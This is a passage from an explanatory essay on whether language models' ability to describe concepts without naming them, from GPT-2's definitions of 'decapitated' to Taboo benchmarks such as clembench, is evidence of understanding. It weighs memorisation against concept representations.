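# Does describing a concept without naming it show that a language model understands it?

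## What the test asks, and how memorised text could pass it

A person who has forgotten the word "umbrella" can still describe one as the folding thing with a handle and a cloth top that you hold over your head in the rain. A listener concludes that the speaker knows what an umbrella is and has only forgotten the name. The circumlocution test applies the same reasoning to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The tester asks a model to convey a concept without naming it, and treats success as evidence that the model understands the concept.

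Research on language loss gives the reasoning some support in people. According to *Naming and Knowing Revisited*, researchers think that patients with the classical forms of aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage, lose access to words but keep their knowledge of the things the words name. But *Primary progressive aphasia*, a clinical review, describes patients who talk around words more and more because the concepts themselves are fading. They say "animal" or "thing" instead of "dachshund", and may ask what broccoli is. Talking around a word is therefore a good sign only if the description would pick out the right object.

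A further difficulty with language models is that they learn about umbrellas only from text, which includes many ready-made descriptions, whereas most people have handled umbrellas and read few definitions of them. The forum post *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* argued that GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, shows a sign of something like an idea behind its words, because it says the same thing another way when someone blocks the word it was about to use. Sceptics can reply that the training text contained those other wordings too.

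### How a model produces a description

Developers train a language model on a very large collection of text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model takes a sequence of tokens as input and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text.

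The size of the adjustment depends on a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. If the next word is "rain", the penalty is about 0.7 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 when the model gave it 0.01.

Training directly supplies a language model only with information about which words tend to occur together. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, use the example of a model that continues "The sandwich contains peanut" with "butter and jelly". On the face of it, information about which words occur together does not include what a sandwich is.

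To write a sentence, the model repeats the prediction step. Suppose the text so far is "You hold it over your head when it". The model might give "rains" a probability of 0.7 and "is" 0.1, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest (these numbers are invented). The software around the model picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the draw is random, the same model can give a dull description one time and an odd one the next. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the probabilities a model has learned with any single sample from them.

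This scheme also covers forbidden words, the words a describer may not use. An instruction not to say "umbrella" is part of the text so far, and in a model that follows instructions, it lowers the probability of "umbrella". Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the total probability of the other tokens rises. Avoiding the word is therefore unimpressive, and the more interesting question is why the tokens that replace it form a good description.

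The training procedure does not settle that question. Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple training objective does not imply simple internal processing. They compare training to evolution, where survival and reproduction gave rise to territorial defence and social bonds. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives evidence that a system that outputs one token at a time can prepare a word well before writing it. Researchers gave the company's model, Claude, the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and found internal activity for the word "rabbit" before Claude began the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed that activity, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit".

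### Four sources of a good description

A model that describes an umbrella well might be reproducing a memorised passage word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that certain models in Meta's Llama family have memorised very large parts of some well-known books. The researchers could rebuild one heavily memorised book by giving a model a single opening passage and letting it continue. A dictionary entry for "umbrella" is far shorter than a book, and copies of it are probably all over the web.

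The model might instead be reproducing a familiar passage with synonyms swapped in. For example, the training text might contain "a folding canopy on a stick that protects you from rain", and the model might write "a folding cover on a pole that shields you from rain". A search for the model's exact wording would find nothing, even though the model changed only three words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts such near-copies as text that the model has already seen. Under its definition, a passage belongs to the training data if some training passage of equal length lies within a chosen distance of it, called the tolerance and written ε. The distance could be the number of tokens one has to change to turn one passage into the other. If each word is one token, the umbrella description counts as a near-copy only if the tolerance is at least three.

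A model can produce common phrasing without having memorised any particular passage. "Keeps you dry", "when it rains" and "over your head" are so frequent that a model could join them from word statistics. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared the output of some early models with their training text. Runs of a few words were rarely new, while runs of more than six words almost always were. For models trained on Wikitext-103, a standard collection of text, 2% to 3% of the word pairs in their output were new, compared with 6% in text that the researchers had kept out of training.

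A model can also use word statistics to correctly answer questions that seem to require understanding. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* discusses the sentence "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster." A model can work out that "it" refers to the sports car merely because "sports car" often appears near "fast" and "mail truck" near "slow".

Finally, the description could come from a representation of the concept, meaning an internal pattern that the model also uses for other tasks. A model with such a representation of an umbrella should be able to work out that one full of holes won't keep off the rain, or that a newspaper will do in an emergency. Anthropic's researchers found something similar when they asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They looked at the model's features, which are directions in its internal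 activity that tend to be active when a particular concept is present. The features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with the features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the question and its answer, there would have been no such intermediate step to replace.

There are no sharp boundaries between these sources. As the tolerance ε rises, the matches go from exact copies to near-copies, and then to sentences that only resemble what people usually write about umbrellas. A model that has learned enough statistics about umbrellas, rain, wind and wet hallways has also already captured part of what an umbrella is. The absence of copying doesn't show that a concept is present either, since *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often learn facts without memorising any document that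 contains them.

A text's wording and its content can also both leave traces in a model. *Hubble* (2025) inserted one of two paraphrases into a model's training data and later tested which one the model assigned a higher probability. A preference for the inserted wording appeared after as few as four copies. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude from a wide range of such work that memorised fragments, word-sequence statistics, rough rules of thumb and concept-like features can all exist in one model. They think it makes more sense to ask which of these mechanisms a model is using for a given task than what language models are in general. That seems right, and it means that a model could describe umbrellas using a concept and theodolites using a partly memorised encyclopedia entry.

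### How much a pass should change an opinion

Since several sources can produce the same description, the value of a pass depends on a comparison. Statisticians call it a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (probability of a pass if the model understands) ÷ (probability of a pass if it has only memorised text and common phrasing)

The odds that a model understands, after it passes the test, are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. The numbers here are illustrative. If a model that understands umbrellas would describe one successfully with probability 0.95, and a model with only memorised text would do so with probability 0.80, the ratio is about 1.2. Someone who thought the chance of understanding was 50% should then raise it only to 54%. If the probabilities on a harder test are 0.90 and 0.10, the ratio is 9, and the same person should move from 50% to 90%.

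Almost all of the difference comes from the lower number. A harder test is useful to the extent that a model can't pass it with memorised text but can still pass it if it has the concept.

Failing the easy test would change the 50% estimate that the model understands much more than passing it would. The probability of failure is 0.05 for a model that understands and 0.20 for one that doesn't, a ratio of one quarter, so a failure would lower the estimate to 20%. Repeating the easy test with other household objects doesn't help much. Ten independent passes would give a combined ratio of about 5.6 in favour of understanding, but these passes are not independent, because training text that describes umbrellas well also describes scissors and ladders well.

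Researchers can badly misjudge how well a model could score on a test without understanding it. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe how BERT, an early language model from Google, scored close to human level on a test of reasoning about arguments. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote and that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" fitted the argument. A research group then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, whatever the argument said. When the group altered the test to remove these cues, BERT did little better than guessing.

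It would also be a mistake to assume that models have the same ratio as people. Someone who doesn't know what an umbrella is for rarely has polished descriptions of one memorised, so for people the lower number in the ratio, the chance of passing without understanding, is small. A commenter on *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* similarly argued that people who pass such tests can usually reason with the concept too, but that this correlation seems to break down in AI, so a pass means less. More recently, the abstract of the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggested that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If so, the ratio has to be estimated from evidence about models, and much of the dispute over the circumlocution test is about how large the lower number is for them.

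### Three senses of "understand"

The upper number has a separate problem because people disagree about what "understand" covers. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey that asked language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

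According to Mitchell and Krakauer, people who believe language models understand point mainly to the quality of the models' text and their scores on language tests. Opponents say that training on text teaches the form of language without its meaning, and that fluent output surprises us because we have poor intuitions about what statistics can do at this scale. Mitchell and Krakauer held that human understanding rests on concepts, by which they meant mental models that include causes. They thought the language models of the time, such as GPT-3, lacked these concepts, but they left open the possibility of a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Today's models far surpass GPT-3. The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate three things people may mean by "understanding".

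One sense of understanding is the ability to use the concept. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, trace this sense to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein: a person understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts. A text-only test bears directly on this ability, but describing a thing is only one way to use the concept. To show why one kind of success is not enough, Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of past observations, and EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. But EQUATION can also make predictions for times that are not in the table, which LOOK-UP cannot do.

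Others use "understands" to mean that the model has a suitable internal representation. On this view EQUATION is better even where the scores are equal, because its formula captures how distance depends on time. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends an account of this type, which requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the thing in question and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that current systems often meet this standard, though in a fractured way that falls short of scientific understanding. In this sense of the word, a good description is at best indirect evidence of understanding. Potts and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can pass an unsophisticated model and can also fail one that has the right internals, so researchers have to examine the internals as well. One proposal, the input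 count, combines the two approaches by counting how many different inputs for a concept lead to the same internal pattern or output.

The remaining sense of understanding is experience of the thing. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle. A model can use the word but has never had the sensation, and on this view, understanding a tickle means connecting the word with a feeling. A text-only circumlocution test cannot show whether a model has this kind of understanding. People have written so much about how rain feels that a model could produce the right words whether or not it had ever felt anything. A pass is therefore about equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

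## GPT-2 explains the word "decapitated"

Douglas Summers-Stay posted *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* on the forum LessWrong on 2 January 2020, in reply to people who called GPT-2 "just huge statistics". He partly agreed with them. GPT-2 had no senses, so it could at best have the kind of understanding that people get from reading, and he assumed that it had no conscious experience. But he thought it too strict to rule out understanding on those grounds. Someone who never fought in the Vietnam War can still understand it "in an abstract sense", well enough to define it, summarise it and answer questions about it in their own words. Teachers set such tasks to find out whether pupils have understood something or only memorised it, and GPT-2 could do many of them with a suitable prompt.

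Summers-Stay argued from this that if someone blocks GPT-2's most likely next word, "other ways of saying the same thing" are already active, and the model will use one of those instead. He thought it reasonable to say that the model has an "idea" of what to say, and eventually to drop the quotation marks.

### The Indiana Jones prompt

Summers-Stay tested the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. He prompted it with the sentence "Indiana Jones ducked as he entered the cave to avoid being decapitated," followed by an unfinished explanation of what "decapitated" means in that sentence. The model had to supply the definition. The software drew each token at random from the ten that the model rated most probable.

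Summers-Stay announced ten results but listed eleven. Two were just "cut off", and others included "to chop off", "sliced off" and "to be killed". One was about cutting a branch from a tree, and another, "The captain of the ship was killed in the cave", was not a definition at all. All eleven mention cutting or killing, but only one, "to have a head chopped off", mentions a head. When he asked for sentences containing "decapitate", the results were usually consistent with killing but again rarely mentioned heads. He concluded that GPT-2's concept of decapitation was approximately right.

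Failing to mention the head is a serious fault in a circumlocution test. A guesser who read "cut off" would probably say "severed" or "amputated", and one who read "to be killed" could name almost any violent death. Only one answer in eleven would reliably lead to the right word. The prompt even hinted at the head, since people duck to protect their heads.

Nobody blocked a word in this trial either. "Decapitated" was in the prompt, and the model could use it again. Definitions usually avoid the word they define, so a model that imitates definitions will mostly avoid it too. One of the eleven answers was "to cut off, cut off by decapitation", which would break the rules of a game with forbidden words. Later experiments with the party game Taboo did enforce such rules. The trial therefore shows that GPT-2 could partly define a word, but it doesn't support the blocking argument.

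GPT-2 had a shaky grasp of beheading, but any current chatbot can define "decapitated". Five years after OpenAI trained GPT-2, the software developer Simon Willison put the cost of training a model of its class at around $20. The blocking argument is still relevant because it applies to any model that gives probabilities to possible next words.

### What blocking a word does

Suppose that the text so far is "To be decapitated is to have your head" and that a model considers only four continuations. (The numbers are invented, and each phrase counts as one token to keep the sums short.) If the software removes the likeliest continuation, the other three have a total probability of only 0.40. To make them add up to 1 again, the software divides each by 0.40:

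new probability = old probability ÷ (1 − probability of the blocked continuation)

| Continuation | Before blocking | After blocking "cut off" |
|---|---|---|
| cut off | 0.60 | 0 |
| chopped off | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| removed | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| severed | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The model now produces a fluent substitute every time. Summers-Stay was right that the alternatives were there before anyone blocked a word. In this example the network does no further computation, because the software only deletes one number and rescales the others.

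A table of word frequencies would do the same. Suppose a set of crime novels contains 100 sentences in which "have your head" comes before one of these four phrases: "cut off" in 60, "chopped off" in 20, "removed" in 12 and "severed" in 8. If we exclude "cut off" and draw one of the remaining 40 sentences at random, the probabilities of the other three phrases are again 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Nobody would say the table understands beheading, so the likelihood ratio for a fluent substitute is close to 1.

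The substitute can also change the meaning. Summers-Stay reported that, when a prompt asked for the current US president, GPT-2 gave fairly high probabilities to both Barack Obama and Donald Trump, because its training text spanned several years. If "Obama" is blocked there, the model may well produce "Trump", which is fluent but makes a different claim.

GPT-2 did have one clear advantage over a frequency table organised by whole sentences. The Indiana Jones sentence was probably nowhere in its training text, so such a table would have had no row for it. GPT-2 still produced something relevant, so it had generalised from other text, though it is harder to tell how far. It could have ignored most of the sentence and relied on words that often appear near "decapitated", which would explain why it so often failed to mention the head.

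The blocking argument also doesn't explain why the four phrases are probable together. One internal pattern for beheading might raise the probability of all of them, which is roughly what Summers-Stay had in mind. Or the network might have learned four separate associations with the preceding words. The output probabilities could be identical in both cases, so researchers would have to interfere with the network's internal activity, as Anthropic's researchers did with "rabbit", and see whether the four phrases all become less likely together.

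### Opposites and contradictions

Summers-Stay warned readers not to take his conclusion too far, and his own post contains much of the best evidence against it. He cited *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which compared the probabilities that models gave to similar sentences. He illustrated the problem with "People need to use their air conditioner on a hot day" and three variants. One changes "hot" to "lovely", another changes "need" to "don't need", and the last makes both changes. A model that applies the concept consistently should favour "need" for the hot day and "don't need" for the lovely one. According to Summers-Stay, GPT-2 did worse than chance on problems like this.

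That is true of only part of the study. Zhou and colleagues scored each sentence by averaging the log probabilities that the model assigned to its words, and they counted the higher-scoring sentence as the model's choice. On single questions, the medium-sized GPT-2 mostly beat chance. When choosing between a sensible and a senseless statement, such as one about working 8 hours a day and one about working 25, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 99% for people.

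The results below chance came from paired questions. One question might offer the sentences "People usually like wealth" and "People hardly like wealth". Its partner replaces "like" with "hate", which reverses the right answer. Zhou and colleagues called a model consistent if it got both questions right or both wrong, so random guessing would be consistent half the time. GPT-2 medium was consistent in only 24% of pairs made by adding, deleting or replacing words, and in 51% of pairs made by swapping two words.

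A score so far below 50% means that in about three quarters of those pairs, the model got exactly one question right, typically because it made the same choice both times. A model that always favours "usually", the more common word, would do this. The other models in the study, including the much better trained RoBERTa, also scored below 50% on these three kinds of change, so GPT-2 was not alone in this weakness. However, the researchers tested only the two smallest versions of GPT-2, the larger of which had 345 million weights, less than a quarter as many as the model that defined "decapitated".

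This also resolves a puzzle that a commenter raised about how two of Summers-Stay's claims could both be right. He had written that GPT-2 gives similar probabilities to a sentence and its opposite, but also that it is more likely to generate a true sentence than its opposite. His example was "Polar bears are found in the Arctic", which is more probable than the version with "not found" because "not found" is a rarer phrase. A model that slightly favours positive wording regardless of the facts will be right about polar bears in the Arctic but wrong whenever the true statement is the negative one. Summers-Stay suggested that GPT-2 had linked polar bears to the Arctic largely regardless of whether the link was "found in" or "not found in".

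An ordinary description would not reveal this defect, because most descriptions list what a thing is and does, and a model can put "Arctic", "white" and "bear" together without handling a "not". Questions in which a "not" reverses the right answer therefore test for it better than another request for a definition. Newer models still show some problems of this kind when researchers look at raw probabilities. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reported that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from improbable ones.

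Summers-Stay blamed GPT-2's trouble with opposites on its training text, which consisted of sentences that make sense and so gave the model no examples of nonsense to avoid. This explanation is a little too simple, because ordinary training does lower the probability of words the writer didn't use. But it doesn't distinguish a contradiction from a sensible sentence that the writer didn't write.

He cited a remedy from Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They collected pairs of sentences that people had labelled as contradictory and trained a dialogue model with an extra penalty proportional to −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to a word in the contradictory sentence. With natural logarithms and no scaling, the penalty is about 0.1 if p is 0.1 and about 2.3 if p is 0.9. They found that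 this made the model more logically consistent, which suggests that better training could reduce the problem and that the failure was not a fixed limit of models that learn from text.

In the comments under the post, FeepingCreature described another failure, the "GPT swerve", in which a sentence starts out in favour of recycling, gives as the reason that recycling does nothing for the environment, and ends up against it. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked whether this meant GPT-2 understood "recycling" but not "in favor of" and "against". Summers-Stay more or less agreed. He thought that GPT-2 had correctly connected recycling with improving the environment, but that some of its training text affirmed the connection and some denied it, and the model had no way to settle on one view.

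### The reply from teachers' grades

Because of these failures, one commenter objected that passing the test shows less about a machine than about a person, and wanted to reserve "understand" for systems that can also reason with a concept. If experts say GPT-2 understands language, the commenter argued, many people will conclude that it can reason, which is a worse mistake than thinking it can't write a definition.

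Summers-Stay replied in terms of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use to rank kinds of learning. In it, explaining an idea counts as comprehension, while reasoning with the idea falls under other categories, such as application or analysis. So GPT-2 could comprehend recycling and still reason poorly about it. Summers-Stay said that GPT-2 could do a little deduction, though not well. Wei Dai doubted that the scheme applies to AI systems, because teachers designed it for human minds and AI systems don't develop in the same way.

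The reply makes the claim clearer but much narrower. Most people who ask whether a model understands umbrellas want to know what else it can do with the concept, and "comprehension" in this sense is little evidence of that. A teacher's test is also hard to apply to GPT-2. Teachers can tell when pupils are using their own words because they know the textbook, but GPT-2's training text came from about 8 million web documents, and Summers-Stay did not check whether any of them contained "to have a head chopped off".

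Other commenters were blunter. One called GPT-2 a "remixing engine", and another suspected "extreme memorization" but granted that there was some kind of understanding. The first held that a system must know why it holds a belief in order to understand, and Summers-Stay ended that exchange by agreeing that they saw GPT-2 similarly but used the word "understand" differently. His later work moved towards testing abilities separately. In August 2020 he ran 157 tests of GPT-3's commonsense reasoning for Marcus and Davis, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. In *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?*, Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021) asked GPT-3 many types of question about a single passage and found that its accuracy depended on the type.

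### Can text alone give meaning?

A more radical objection is that no verbal test could have helped GPT-2's case. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning at all. By form they meant the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

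M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains the pairs (e, i) in which someone can use e to convey i. If e is "Open the window!", then i concerns an actual window. Understanding means getting from e to i. Text contains only the expressions, so learning M from text would be like learning a two-column list from its first column alone.

Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It manages small talk well, and when A describes a catapult for coconuts, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has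 only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything, so it has nothing useful to say. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea as a prompt, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

If Bender and Koller are right, a description made only of words can't show understanding, however good it is. "To have a head chopped off" connects "decapitated" with other words, but not with an actual head. They also cite the philosophical point that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, and a definition of "decapitated" is in effect a dictionary entry. A correct guess by a human wouldn't change this, because the guesser may be supplying all the meaning, just as A in the story can make sense of the octopus's replies even though the octopus can't. On this view, a better test would ask the model to pick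 out the right object or picture.

The bear story has proved a poor prediction, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. But this success alone doesn't refute the argument, because the web is a far richer source than two people's chatter and contains plenty of such advice. Many current models also learn from pictures, so the argument doesn't cover them. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn meaning to the extent that its training data connected words with something else, but they denied that more text would be enough. They argued that people keep forming new intents, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies.

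Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, rejected Bender and Koller's assumption that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. Many meaningful expressions have no such link. For example, nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine or an accordion the size of an aphid. Even "postage stamp" is hard to tie to particular objects, since a stamp could be made of clear glass, be too small to see, or exist only as an online record. Roughly, something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

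Piantadosi and Hill therefore favoured conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. They compared it with the physical law *f* = *ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration without strictly defining any of them. Most people can't say what mass ultimately is, yet the equation means something to them. On this account, reference is one optional part of a concept's role, and it matters more for some concepts than others.

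Piantadosi and Hill also had an answer to the one-column problem. Human concepts shape what people write, so a learner may be able to infer the relations between those concepts from the writing, much as physicists inferred facts about gravity from the moon's movement. The octopus would then not need to memorise infinitely many replies, just as a physicist does not need to memorise every position of the moon. As evidence, they cited work in which a model trained on text recovered the main geometry of colour space (which colours are close to which) without having seen a colour.

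This view fits the "decapitated" trial better than a plain yes or no. GPT-2 connected the word to cutting and killing but mostly not to heads. It had part of the concept's role, as someone might if they had seen the word only in stories about battles. Summers-Stay came close to the same theory when he wrote that GPT-2 had placed its words in a graph-like structure of relationships.

But a description doesn't settle whether a model understands on Piantadosi and Hill's theory either. They held that the relevant relations are among a model's internal states, and that we can't learn what they are from its architecture or its training text. A description shows a few of these relations from the outside, and the frequency table could reproduce those. Opposites are a hard case for the theory too. As Summers-Stay pointed out, "black" and "white" appear in almost the same contexts, since one can buy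 a crayon or paint a wall in either colour. Their roles differ in only a few places, and a short description could easily miss all of them.

If understanding a concept depends on its relations to other concepts, a tester should change one relation and see whether the model adjusts the others. Piantadosi and Hill give the example that once credit cards became a form of payment, people immediately knew they could use them to buy stamps. For "decapitated", a tester might describe an animal that has its brain and heart in its chest and uses its head only to lure fish, then ask whether decapitation would kill it. A model that had only linked the word with killing would probably answer yes.

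## Playing Taboo with language models

Taboo is a party game for a describer and a guesser. The describer draws a card with a target word and, usually, five forbidden words. The describer has to get the guesser to say the target without using any word on the card. Words from the same root are also forbidden, so a ban on "rain" covers "rainy".

Forbidding only a concept's name makes the test easy, because ordinary descriptions rarely use the name. Taboo also forbids related words. An umbrella card might forbid "rain", "wet", "dry", "handle" and "fold", which rules out nearly all the stock phrases. The describer then has to find something else that is true of umbrellas, such as that people leave them on trains or that a strong wind turns them inside out. A model that can do this is less likely to be relying on common phrasing, so a pass should be stronger evidence of understanding than a pass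 when only the name is forbidden.

Real Taboo cards often forbid the words that models tend to use. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) asked two models to describe the target words of 194 Italian Taboo cards without telling them which words were forbidden. Between 66% and 75% of the descriptions broke the rules, mostly by using a forbidden word or one related to it. The remaining quarter to a third already followed the rules, so in those cases the card didn't rule out any of the words the model had used.

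Even when the forbidden words rule out the most common phrasing, the next most common may still be available. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) includes a game in which the target was "winter" and the forbidden words were "cold", "snow" and "season". Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave the clue "Time of year with shortest days and lowest temperatures", and the guesser got it immediately. The clue replaces "season" with "time of year" and "cold" with "lowest temperatures", and is close to a dictionary definition. A model could plausibly produce it by swapping a few synonyms into memorised text.

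### Taboo as a benchmark

Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023), in *clembench*, turned Taboo into a regular test for language models, apparently for the first time. A program that they call the Game Master runs each game. It gives the describer a target and three forbidden words, checks the clue and passes it to the guesser, which is usually a second copy of the same model. After a wrong guess, the describer can add another clue. The guesser has three attempts, and a game that ends with a correct answer on guess n scores

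score = 100 ÷ n

A correct guess earns 100 points on the first try, 50 on the second and about 33 on the third. A pair that never guesses the word gets 0.

Chalamalasetti and colleagues sampled the forbidden words from a thesaurus. For "mark", they might be "label", "tag" and "stamp". This probably restricts the describer less than a printed Taboo card, whose makers choose words that people want to say. A thesaurus lists synonyms, often for several meanings of the target, and a describer may not have wanted to use any of them.

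The table shows results for 59 target words. The numbers of games follow from the published percentages.

| Describer and guesser | Games finished without a violation | Average score in those games | Games won, out of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna and Vicuna | 3 | 100 | 3 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3 | 17 | 76 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 | 41 | 72 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 41 | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 39 | 94 | 37 |
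| GPT-4 and GPT-4 | 56 | 76 | 48 |

By 2023, GPT-4 could win about four games in five when it played both describer and guesser. The describer seems to have mattered more than the guesser. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the guesser hardly changed the number of wins (30 and 29), but replacing it as the describer raised wins to 37.

Chalamalasetti and colleagues also sorted the targets by how often they appear on the web. When GPT-3.5 played itself, its average score was 87 for the most frequent words, 73 for the middle group and 57 for the least frequent. GPT-4's scores fell less, with averages of 83, 72 and 74. The researchers suggest that a describer can prompt for a word in more ways if the word appeared in many contexts in its training data. A sceptic could say that common words come with more ready-made descriptions. The result fits both explanations, since people also know common things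 better than rare ones. Even the least frequent targets were not very rare, occurring at least five times per million words.

Schlangen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people played the same game and averaged 80.5. People would get that score if they needed one guess in about 60% of games and two in the rest, so it doesn't mean that they failed a fifth of the time. Across four clembench games, including Taboo, people averaged 86.9 and o3-mini, the best model on the leaderboard at the time, averaged 82.2.

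More recent clembench scores combine Taboo with many other games. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) reports the official results of a 2026 competition whose organisers tested Qwen3.5, a family of open models, with reasoning switched off. On the public set of games, the model with 2 billion weights scored 10.7 out of 100, the 4-billion model 26.7, the 9-billion model 31.9 and the 27-billion model 60.3. The largest scored slightly higher, 64.3, on a hidden set of similar games. Scores rose steeply with size, but a model could get 60 by playing Taboo well and reading maps poorly, or the reverse.

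### Obeying the ban and conveying the concept

A clue can follow every rule and still lead to the wrong word. *Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a card for "ugly" that forbids "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". The describer offers something that is "not pleasing to the eye", though a strict opponent might object that "not pleasing" is just "displeasing" in two words. The guesser says "Eyesore", and finds "ugly" only after the describer adds that the word is about a quality of a person or thing. A clue can just as easily convey the right word but lose the game by breaking a rule, as "the season when it snows" would for "winter" if "snow" were forbidden.

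We can infer different things about a model from each of these failures. Whether it obeys the ban depends largely on how well it follows instructions. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the share of finished games rose from 29% to 69%, while the average score in finished games stayed about the same. Chalamalasetti and colleagues concluded that the two models had similar knowledge and that OpenAI had trained the newer one to follow prompts better. A model may therefore have the concept but break the ban because it is bad at following rules. It may also keep the ban without knowing what the word means, because "it is a kind of thing" is legal on almost any card.

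In clembench, a model can break the rules without using a forbidden word. The describer must begin every clue with the label "CLUE:", and the Game Master aborts the game if the label is missing. One game with the target word "Israel" ended for this reason alone. The share of finished games therefore partly measures formatting, which has nothing to do with concepts.

Scoring the two abilities separately can mislead, because the average score covers only the games that a pair finished. Vicuna, a small open model, got a perfect 100 from just three games. By this score, GPT-4 also appears to have played better with GPT-3.5 as its guesser (94) than with itself (76), although it won 11 fewer games that way. The aborted games missing from the average may well have been the harder ones. The last column of the table avoids this problem because it includes every game and counts one as a success only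 if the describer kept the rules and the guesser found the word.

clembench's overall score tries to combine the two by multiplying the average share of finished games by the average quality of those games. *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* (2026), another paper from the 2026 competition, describes them as two failure modes for this reason. Li's results show how much can hide in the product. After training, Li's 2-billion-weight model went from 10.7 to 38.9 on the public games. The share of finished games nearly tripled, from 27% to 79%, but quality rose only from 39 to 50. Most of the improvement came from learning to play at all.

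Describing and guessing also seem to be partly separate skills. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 on successful games of Taboo, one as a describer and one as a guesser. They then tested each copy in the other role, with a larger model as its partner. Each scored about 13 points lower in that role than the original model. If practice in one role improved the model's understanding of the concepts, we would expect some benefit in the other. The training may only have taught each copy the habits of its role, and the study tested one small model on few games. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that describes a concept well can also recognise it from a description.

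### Three ways to ban a word

The Italian study by Candussio and colleagues more directly tests the difference between obeying the ban and conveying the word, because the researchers changed how they enforced the ban and had people do some of the guessing. They copied 194 cards from a printed Italian edition of the game. The describers were the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion weights. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without written reasoning before its answer. Each description could have at most 30 words.

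In the simplest method, the researchers prompted the model with the target word and the forbidden words, and told it to describe the target without using the forbidden words or any others from the same root. They did not say that the target word was also off limits, because they wanted to see how often the models would use it without a warning.

Another method was to block tokens while the model wrote, by setting their probability to zero. This is the operation behind Summers-Stay's blocking argument, except that here someone checked what the model wrote instead. Candussio and colleagues tried two versions:

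- In the version that blocked in advance, the software reduced each forbidden word to its stem and banned every token that shared a beginning with it, for the whole description. This was crude. On the card for *accipicchia*, an exclamation of surprise, one forbidden phrase was *per la miseria*. Because *per* and *la* are ordinary Italian words for "for" and "the", the software banned 2,171 tokens, including the start of *larghezza* ("width").
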